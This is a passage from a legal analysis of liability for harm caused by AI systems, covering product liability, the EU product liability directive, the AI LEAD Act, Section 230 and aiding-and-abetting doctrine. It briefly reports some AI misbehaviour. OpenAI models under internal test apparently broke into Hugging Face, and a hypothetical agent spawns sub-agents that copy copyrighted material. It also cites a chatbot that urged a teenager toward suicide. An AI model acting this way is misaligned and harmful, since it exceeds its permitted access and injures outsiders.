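Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-utility* test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which usually depends on whether a safer design was practical. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a safer design. California allows either test, and under risk-utility, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability* describes a case in which Autoliv, which made an airbag part, failed to meet this burden because it offered no evidence that the part's benefits outweighed its risks.

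The methotrexate patient may not be able to rely on the first test, even though nobody expects pharmacy software to suggest a potentially fatal dose. California courts reserve the test for products that people can judge from everyday experience, and few people know how often a dosing model should be wrong. Expectations also depend on marketing, so a chatbot sold for drafting emails might pass where a product called a "dosing assistant" would fail.

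Under the second test, the patient can point to a good alternative design. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, has long advised pharmacies to set their software to a weekly default for methotrexate and to block daily orders until someone confirms that the patient has cancer. A similar check on the model's output would cost little. Most harmful outputs have no such simple fix. If preventing an error requires further training that makes the model worse at other tasks, the developer can count the lost benefits in its favour, including benefits to people who never paid for the model.

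The risk-utility test resembles negligence, since both depend on what precautions were reasonable. But under the risk-utility test, the jury judges the model rather than the developer's conduct. A developer that followed every industry practice can still lose if a practical safer design existed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All of this assumes that an AI system is a product. The leading American decision on that point concerns Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He left his basketball team and began seeing a therapist, who did not know about the app. In February 2024, five days after his parents took away his phone, he found it and wrote to his favourite character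 that he could "come home right now". The chatbot's reply urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death of Garcia's son.

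Nor did she hold that everything a chatbot produces is a product. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and Conway kept that limit. Character.AI was a product only "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included:

- no check on users' ages;
- no way to report a problem;
- no way for users to exclude indecent content;
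- characters programmed with human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices. The distinction is easy to apply to an age check but harder with how a model speaks, because that reaches the user only as words.

Product liability would be harder to apply to an AI system that suggests drug doses, because a suggested dose is information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A dosing model inside ordering software seems closer to the chart, while general medical advice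 from a chatbot is closer to the mushroom guide. A case now in California could raise the question of whether product liability covers such advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor blames inaccurate advice from ChatGPT for his delay in seeking care before a massive pulmonary embolism.

Under product liability, it still matters somewhat whether a person or the AI system takes the last step. When a person reads a model's output and acts on it, the developer can argue that the harm came from ideas rather than a product. That argument is much weaker when an AI agent submits an order itself.

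The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### The claim against Google

Google did not sell Character.AI. Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component, a part that another company builds into a finished product. Under the rule Conway applied, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

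According to Garcia, the founders had developed the chatbot model LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They began work on their start-up while still at Google, which later supplied the computing hardware that Character.AI depended on. Conway held that using technology merely similar to what Google had made public would not make Google a component supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that its cloud services were necessary to build and run it. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. In The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025), a Google spokesman denied that the company had made the app "or any component part of it".

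Because the case settled, it is unclear how far this reasoning extends. If supplying essential computing power counts as taking part in the integration, a cloud company could become liable for its largest customers' designs. Conway herself cited an earlier case in which a supplier designed car seats jointly with the carmaker, and the court did not consider that substantial participation.

### A sound base model in a faulty product

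*O'Neil* shows how far California courts will go to protect the maker of a part that is not itself defective. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier in the 1960s. He breathed asbestos dust there and died decades later of a cancer that asbestos causes. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had supplied the ship's valves and pumps at least 20 years before he came aboard. The dust came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made.

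The family argued that Crane and Warren could foresee that the navy would use asbestos with their equipment. The court held that this was not enough. A manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it "participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use" of the two. The court also discussed the narrower component-parts rule, under which the maker of a sound component is not liable for defects in the finished product. (The maker of the finished product *is* liable for a defective component that it bought from someone else.)

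Suppose the developer's original model handles methotrexate correctly, but the model learns the daily dose when the health-software firm trains it on old prescriptions. The developer should then avoid product liability, even if it was predictable that some firm would train a model on bad data. Under the sufficient-ground version of the proposed rule, the developer would be liable if the modified model still counted as its system.

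A valve and a gasket are separate objects, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would need a way to tell whether the defect came from the developer or from whoever fine-tuned the model. An expert could test this by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same refill request many times. If only the fine-tuned model suggests daily doses, the fine-tuning probably introduced the error. If both do, the developer supplied a defective component, at least if it offered the model for medical work.

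The developer could also lose its protection by helping with the integration. If its engineers chose the old prescriptions or designed the dosing feature with the firm, the patient could argue that the developer took part. A standard fine-tuning tool that any customer can use is weaker evidence of participation. *O'Neil* also left open the possibility of liability for a product that needs a defective part to work, such as a model that could run only with a connector known to corrupt dosing fields.

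### The EU directive

European legislation will soon settle whether software counts as a product, a question American judges have left open. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Article 4(1) expressly includes software, which covers AI systems and software supplied as an online service, according to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024).

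Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This last factor would help the patient in the variation where the pharmacist types in the daily dose and the checking model raises no alarm.

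A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of a safety update, and the software is still under the manufacturer's control. This includes models that a developer runs on its own servers.

Component makers are liable under Article 8 if their defective component made the finished product defective. They have a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the instructions they were given. The developer of a sound base model is therefore about as well protected from liability as in California.

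Under Article 8(2), anyone who makes a **substantial modification** to a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, Article 4(18) applies two conditions. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the risk.

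Turning a general-purpose model into a dosing tool seems like a substantial modification, but a developer that sells fine-tuning to hospitals has presumably foreseen it. The directive also treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it. The health-software firm would still be a manufacturer, because it developed and branded its own product. But the developer may also be liable for an error the firm introduced if a court treats the firm's work as an authorised modification of the developer's product, though not if the court treats it as a new product built around a sound component.

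**Third parties' acts** do not reduce liability under Article 13(1) when a defect also contributed to the damage. In the earlier example, the developer paid only its 15% share of the patient's $1 million loss. If its model was defective and contributed to that loss, a European court could order the developer to pay the full amount and leave it to seek contributions from the others. The same article would apply to a shooting like the one at Florida State University. Law360 reported OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument might help show that ChatGPT was not defective, but if a defect in ChatGPT helped cause the deaths, the gunman's crime would not lower the award.

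**Open-source software** is exempt under Article 2(2) only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption covers a hobbyist who posts a model for free, but probably not a company that releases a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, because under the directive free supply also counts as commercial when it forms part of a business.

Victims also get help with proof. Article 9 lets a court order a company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. Article 10 has courts presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, much as Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness. Courts also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the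 defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

A directive binds private companies only once a country puts it into national law, and the deadline for doing so is December 9, 2026. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight other countries had published bills, according to an updated version of LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025). Germany, one of the eight, scheduled its parliamentary vote for October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). A press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed.

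Other countries will be late to transpose the directive. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Over the summer, Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A patient injured in one of those countries would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

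### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would settle nationally whether AI systems count as products. It would let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took all possible care.

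The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not argue that nobody designed the behaviour that caused the harm. A plaintiff who alleges careless design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill gives no separate test for a defective condition under strict liability, so courts would have to supply one, and might well adopt the same requirement.

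The bill would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. As in Europe, a change that the developer authorised or could reasonably anticipate would not count as a substantial modification. Using the system as the developer intended is not misuse, so the bill would give the patient little recourse against a pharmacy chain that simply bought the dosing tool. She could still sue the chain for its pharmacist's negligence under state law.

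The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial and reputational injury. It would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, which could raise constitutional objections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* entry lists the bill as being before the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

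### The pharmacy under both tests

In the original story, if the model is defective and the pharmacist approves its daily dose, product liability can hold the developer liable because the defect existed before she reviewed the dose. In the United States, the developer could still argue that her mistake was extraordinary enough to break the chain of causation. The proposed rule would hold the developer liable only if enabling the step that turns output into harm is enough for liability.

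Suppose the agent works correctly but carries out a mistaken order. A doctor means to prescribe 2 milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin but enters 5. Both are common daily doses, and nothing in the patient's record reveals the error. The agent submits the order, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. No better agent would have caught the mistake, so there is no product defect, and the patient has a claim against the doctor. Under the proposed rule, however, the agent performed the step, and if that is sufficient for liability, the developer pays. An exception for harm that a user deliberately ordered wouldn't protect the developer, because the doctor did not intend any harm.

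If the doctor had entered 50 milligrams, an agent that submitted the order without comment might itself be defective, because people reasonably expect pharmacy software to question such a dose. A product liability court therefore has to decide which human errors the agent should catch. The proposed rule avoids that question by making the developer pay for the harm from all of them.

The table is based on the assumptions that any defect comes from the developer's own model, that courts treat the model as a product, and that meeting the conditions of the proposed rule is enough to establish liability.

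| What happens | Product liability | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A defective model suggests a daily dose and the pharmacist approves it | Developer liable | Liable if enabling is enough |
| A defective agent submits the daily dose | Developer liable | Liable |
| A sound agent submits the doctor's undetectable error | Not liable | Liable |
| A defective checking model misses the pharmacist's error | Developer liable | Doubtful, since silence may not be "help" |
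| A poisoner uses a correct answer about drug interactions | Not liable | Liable if enabling is enough |

### What product liability misses

Product liability does not cover much of the damage described so far. In American law, strict product liability generally covers injuries to people and to other property, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The EU directive compensates only natural persons. It covers physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A hospital could not claim under it for encrypted patient files, although a patient injured because the files were unavailable might. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is likewise liable for injuries but not for money the agent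 loses. It adds that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear its AI agent's losses.

Internal use is another gap. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face, so it had not sold the test system to anyone. *Greenman* applies to articles that a manufacturer "places on the market". The EU directive also covers people who make a product for their own use, and "putting into service" includes a first commercial use within the Union. An AI company that used an unreleased agent for work in its Paris office might therefore be covered. A research test in California would not be, and under Article 11(1)(a) a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

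The AI LEAD Act is ambiguous on the same point. Its definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system for their own personal or commercial use, but its tests for a defective design and a defective condition both refer to the time of "sale or distribution".

Some European politicians want to close this gap. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak now wants a liability act that covers testing and development, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argues that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) traces the renewed interest to recent incidents involving AI agents, including harm during testing.

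Stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) raise a similar problem. If a thief copies an unreleased model and uses it to attack a water company, a person who falls ill would have trouble suing under either American product liability law or the EU directive, because the developer never supplied a product and the model may have worked exactly as designed. Negligence fits better, because the patient could argue, as in the anthrax case, that anyone who keeps something so dangerous must guard it with reasonable care. The sufficient-ground version of the proposed rule would go further, making the developer pay even if its security had been excellent, if a stolen model still counts as "its AI system".

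## How the law on intermediaries differs

Internet providers, social networks and gun manufacturers have faced lawsuits over what people did with their products. Courts have worked out when an intermediary (a business that carries, hosts or supplies what others use) is liable for helping, inducing or profiting from another person's wrong, which is called secondary liability. It depends mainly on what the company knew and intended, how much control it had and, under some laws, what it did after someone complained, so a company can supply something essential to the wrong without being liable.

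### Video recorders and file sharing

Much of American law on intermediaries comes from copyright, because suing one company is easier than suing the many people who copy songs. The leading case is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), which builds on two older cases.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, a home video recorder. People could use it lawfully, to record a programme and watch it later, or unlawfully, to copy programmes and sell them. The Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling the machine to the public, because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". A rule like the proposed one would have made Sony liable to the studios for every illegal tape, because the Betamax did the copying.

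In *Grokster* (2005), the Court instead ruled against two companies that distributed file-sharing software, even though the software also had lawful uses. The companies had advertised it to people who had used earlier infringing services, built no filters, and earned more as use grew. The Court held that a company is liable for inducement if it takes active steps to encourage infringement. The software was no closer to the illegal copying than the Betamax had been, so the companies' intent made the difference. The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not have been enough by itself.

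A general-purpose AI model resembles the Betamax, but a developer that advertised its model as the best way to write undetectable malware would look more like Grokster.

### Cox v. Sony

Neither case settled what happens when a company keeps serving a particular customer it knows is breaking the law. Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, received 163,148 notices in roughly two years, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. According to Sony, Cox ended service for only 32 subscribers over infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands who hadn't paid their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

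On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

- the provider *induced* the infringement, as in *Grokster*;
- the provider's service is *tailored* to infringement, meaning that it has no other substantial or commercially significant use.

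Under U.S. copyright law, an intermediary is not liable merely because it knew of infringement and failed to act. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Court's majority seemingly rejected the older "knowledge plus material contribution" standard.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule was too narrow. She wrote that a provider could sell a connection to a man who explains that a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy, and not be liable. She also thought the rule made part of a 1998 copyright statute pointless. That statute protects providers that have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but providers no longer need the protection if they aren't liable for serving known infringers.

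Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted the infringement. She thought it hadn't, because the notices identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have used. This reasoning would protect AI developers much less, because a chatbot company usually has the user's account and the full text of their requests. The majority's rule would protect AI developers as well as it protected Cox, at least in copyright cases.

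Control matters in a separate copyright doctrine, vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The jury had also found Cox liable on this ground, but an appeals court reversed that finding because Cox did not profit directly from the copying.

### Aiding and abetting

Outside copyright, plaintiffs more often rely on aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS posts and that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong to help it succeed.

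The help must be both knowing and substantial. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023), the Court treated these two requirements as working together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The platforms had treated ISIS like their billion other users. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the platforms' algorithms matched some ISIS posts with some users, but the Court considered that passive assistance.

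*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) involved a product much closer to the violence. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they helped rogue dealers sell guns to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most suits against manufacturers over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that the companies were accomplices to illegal sales. The Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion.

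Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico identified no particular sale or dealer. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico didn't claim that rogue dealers got better terms than honest ones. Failing to police the rogue dealers was an omission, and omissions rarely count as aiding and abetting.

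She contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

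An AI developer is probably not an accomplice just because it knows that some of its users are criminals. If it offers a discount to a customer it knows is running a fraud, it faces a serious risk of being treated as one. Most plaintiffs suing over chatbots have no evidence that the developer knowingly helped a particular wrongdoer, so they have good reason to plead negligence instead.

These rulings weaken companies' incentive to prevent harm. A Harvard Law Review comment on the gun case, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), points out that companies lack an incentive to reduce harm to outsiders when the activity causing it is profitable, and that tort law can supply one by making them pay. But aiding and abetting is a serious accusation, and courts have other doctrines, such as negligence, for companies that were merely careless.

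### Section 230 and material contribution

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, gives online services even more protection. A court cannot treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. What the service knew about the information generally makes no difference. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even for posts that the victim had complained about. The immunity doesn't extend to copyright claims, which is why it played no part in *Cox*.

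A service loses Section 230 immunity for any content that it helped to create or develop, even in part. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks whether the service contributed materially to the alleged illegality (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). In the case that established this test, the flat-sharing site Roommates.com required users to disclose legally protected characteristics through drop-down menus before they could use the site. The court held that the site had helped create discriminatory content, according to the Daily Journal. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box where users could write what they liked.

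"Material contribution" therefore means something different here than in California's SB 53, which concerns how much a model contributes to deaths or damage. Under Section 230, it means contributing to what makes the *content* unlawful, regardless of how much damage the content does later.

Section 230 immunity is a poor fit for a model that writes its own answers. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for someone's neighbour, no one else provided that information. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that granting immunity to all generative AI would ignore how often these systems produce new content. They also worry that denying it to all generative AI could weaken protection for other companies and technologies that depend on it. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is much like a search engine. In the pharmacy example,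 the developer would have a plausible Section 230 defence if the model had copied the daily dose from someone else's faulty chart, but a poor one if it had made the dose up.

An agent's actions are even further from what Section 230 covers. The statute concerns publishing, and an agent that deletes a hospital's files hasn't published anything.

### Two rulings on the same day

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also hearing the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, decided two cases about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. The scammers promoted cheap Chinese stocks in schemes to drive up the price and then sell.

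In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. Judge Seeborg refused to give Meta immunity. He gave the hypothetical example of a scammer who asks for an ad promising enormous weekly returns. If the tool adds lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", those words are Meta's, even though the scammer inspired them.

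In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Judge Seeborg conceded that Meta's tools "may well have played a role in the success of the ploy" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The plaintiffs still lost, because the tools were neutral and the scammers had written the lies.

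Under the proposed rule, Meta's help would count in both cases. Amplifying an ad may even be closer to the harm than writing it, since people must see an ad to be defrauded by it.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think *Bouck* is hard to reconcile with earlier cases. Courts had called advertising tools neutral because they work the same way for honest and dishonest users. It is fair to say that a generative tool does too, but Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, and even an honest user's ad would contain words written by Meta's tool.

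Liability can also depend on who created the content. An accomplice is liable only if it had knowledge or intent, but a creator can sometimes be liable without either, for example for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. A developer whose model writes the harmful words may therefore lose both the immunity and the ordinary protections of an intermediary.

In June, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case because a federal statute bars such state-law suits when they are based on false statements that led people to buy securities. The argument that Meta itself made the false statements had defeated the immunity, but it also brought the case within that statute. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason, according to Goldman.

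### What remains undecided

*Bouck* was a ruling on the investors' allegations, and other courts needn't follow it. Developers have also avoided asking courts to decide whether Section 230 protects chatbots. In the radio host Mark Walters' defamation case, OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law and won, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. That removed the risk of a ruling that chatbots have no immunity.

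A later defamation suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), did survive an attempt to dismiss it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case proceed on July 24, saying that this stage depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams was not ready to rule out that a chatbot could understand its own programming.

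Many commentators doubt that Section 230 immunity covers AI-generated content. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes the statute as offering no protection for such content. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) said it "almost certainly" isn't covered, but noted that courts hadn't settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 bill would have excluded generative AI from the immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it.

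An answer from the appeals courts may take years. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticises the decision for exposing platforms to long and expensive lawsuits. The decision also means an AI developer might have to go through a whole trial before an appeals court considers its immunity, and many will settle first, as Character.AI did.

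### Hosting in the European Union

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) contrasts the near-total immunity of intermediaries in American law with the EU's approach, under which a service avoids liability if it promptly takes down illegal content once it knows about it. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, continues this approach.

Under Article 6, a company that stores information at a user's request isn't liable for it while the company has no actual knowledge that it is illegal. For damages claims, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps this exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access. The exemption does not apply if the user was acting under the company's authority or control. A company that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable, because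 the victim still needs a claim under national law or other EU law.

Article 16 sets out how a host comes to know. It must give people an easy electronic way to report content. A proper notice:

- explains why the content is illegal;
- gives its exact location, such as a web address;
- includes the sender's name and email address, except in reports of certain child sexual abuse offences;
- states that the sender honestly believes the notice to be accurate and complete.

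Such a notice counts as actual knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide promptly and tell the sender its decision. Under Article 8, governments can't require hosts to monitor everything. Under Article 7, hosts don't lose the exemption merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content.

Suppose someone in Paris makes a fake sexual image with separate software and uploads it to X. X is a host and can usually wait for a notice before acting. If Grok makes the image, it is hard to say that X is only storing what the user provided. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* reports a scholarly consensus that language models are not platforms and should not have platforms' defences.

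The notice mechanism also suits chatbots poorly. A defamatory post has an address, and deleting it solves most of the problem. A chatbot's false statement may not be stored anywhere publicly accessible, and the model can produce it again in different words. Preventing that would mean filtering the model's output or retraining it. Sites that host other people's models are easier to treat as hosts.

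### Essential help and knowing help

Two invented cases show how far the proposed rule can differ from intermediary law. In the first, a fraudster who speaks no English uses a translation model to court a widow in Ohio online, and she sends him $80,000. Every message goes through the model, and he couldn't deceive her without it. The developer knows nothing about him.

In the second case, a fraudster writes his own emails in perfect English. He tells his account manager at the AI company that he cheats pensioners, and she gives him a discount to keep him as a customer. He uses the model only to tidy a spreadsheet of people who have already paid him.

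If enabling harm is enough for liability, the translation developer is liable under the proposed rule. The company that gave the discount probably isn't, because sorting a list of past victims made none of those frauds easier, and the discount came from an employee, not the AI system. Aiding and abetting law gives nearly the opposite results. The translation developer isn't liable, but the other company may be, because it knowingly gave a criminal special treatment, as the morphine supplier did.

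The second company might still not be liable, because its help must be substantial. A court might decide that a tidy spreadsheet is too trivial, however much the account manager knew. If the customer had been pirating films instead, *Cox* would probably protect the company unless it had encouraged the piracy.

| What happens | Proposed rule, if enabling is enough | US aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|
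| The translation developer knows nothing about the fraudster | Liable | Not liable |
| It knows that some users, whom it can't identify, commit fraud | Liable | Not liable |
| Its staff learn about this fraud and keep serving him | Liable | Possibly liable |
| The other company gives its discount and tidies the spreadsheet | Probably not liable | Possibly liable |
| An agent harms an outsider, and no person intended any wrong | Liable | Probably not liable, with no wrongdoer to help |

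Intermediary law seems to produce fairer results in the fraud cases. To protect the widow, the translation developer would have had to read everyone's messages or stop translating altogether, whereas the other company could have just closed an account.

The last row favours the proposed rule. Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, knew nothing of the copying and couldn't supervise it, while the developer can argue that its product, like the Betamax, has many lawful uses. Secondary liability assumes that somebody else committed the wrong, and here there may be nobody who legally did. Under the proposed rule, the developer is liable because its system performed the step.

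### Would a knowledge requirement help?

A drafter could try to fix the translation case by making developers liable for enabling harm only if they knew about it, but the effect would depend on what they had to know.

A requirement that the developer know *some* users commit fraud would exclude almost no one from liability, since every developer of a popular model knows that. Requiring knowledge of the particular user's plan would protect the translation developer and the maker of the coding tutor whose pupil became a thief, but the rule would then look much like aiding and abetting.

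Developer liability would still be somewhat broader, because the developer need not have intended the harm and the help need not be substantial. It most closely resembles the "knowledge plus material contribution" standard that the Supreme Court seemingly abandoned in *Cox*. Sotomayor's approach would narrow the difference, since she would sometimes infer intent from knowledge. In her example, a person who hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot someone can be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot.

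The amended rule would also cover cases in which the user wronged nobody else, which secondary liability can't. The man who ate bromide and Adam Raine are examples. If a developer knew that a particular teenager was planning suicide and its model went on helping him, the amended rule would apply. But negligence law already covers that developer, and the parents need only show that the developer *should* have known, so a rule that required proof of actual knowledge would be no improvement for such families.

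Applying the knowledge requirement to harm that a system performs itself would be worse. OpenAI wasn't running the monitors that could have warned it about the Hugging Face break-in, so the requirement might have excused it because of its own carelessness. The requirement makes sense only when a system enables someone else to do harm.

Even under the law on intermediaries, courts have to decide when a company knows something. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that software had reviewed the ads, so no human had seen how suspicious they looked. Judge Seeborg called this argument "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman complains that Seeborg passed too quickly over the question of when a machine "knows" something.

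What counts as knowledge matters more for chatbots, because a model processes every word a user types. If that processing counts as the developer's knowledge, developers know about nearly every crime a user openly describes to the chatbot. If only employees' knowledge counts, a developer can stay ignorant by having nobody read the conversations. Henderson and colleagues see the same problem in Section 230, under which companies that put their "head in the sand" may be immune while those that intervene may lose immunity.

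A legislature could treat an alert from the developer's own monitoring software as notice and give the company a short time to respond, as a European host has after a complaint. That would still favour a developer that ran no monitoring. To hold that developer liable, courts would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have monitored its users, which is a question of negligence.

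## Marketplaces for fine-tuned models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can choose whether to monitor its users. It loses that choice once it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. People can also train the model further and share the results on public marketplaces. The best-studied marketplaces deal in image models, and their offerings include software for making sexual pictures of real women without their consent.

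### From base model to picture

Four parties usually contribute to such a picture. The base developer trains a general image model and releases its weights, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs did with Flux. An add-on author trains the model on a small set of pictures to teach it a style, an object or a face. A site such as Civitai or Hugging Face hosts the add-on. A user downloads the add-on, combines it with the base model and describes the picture they want.

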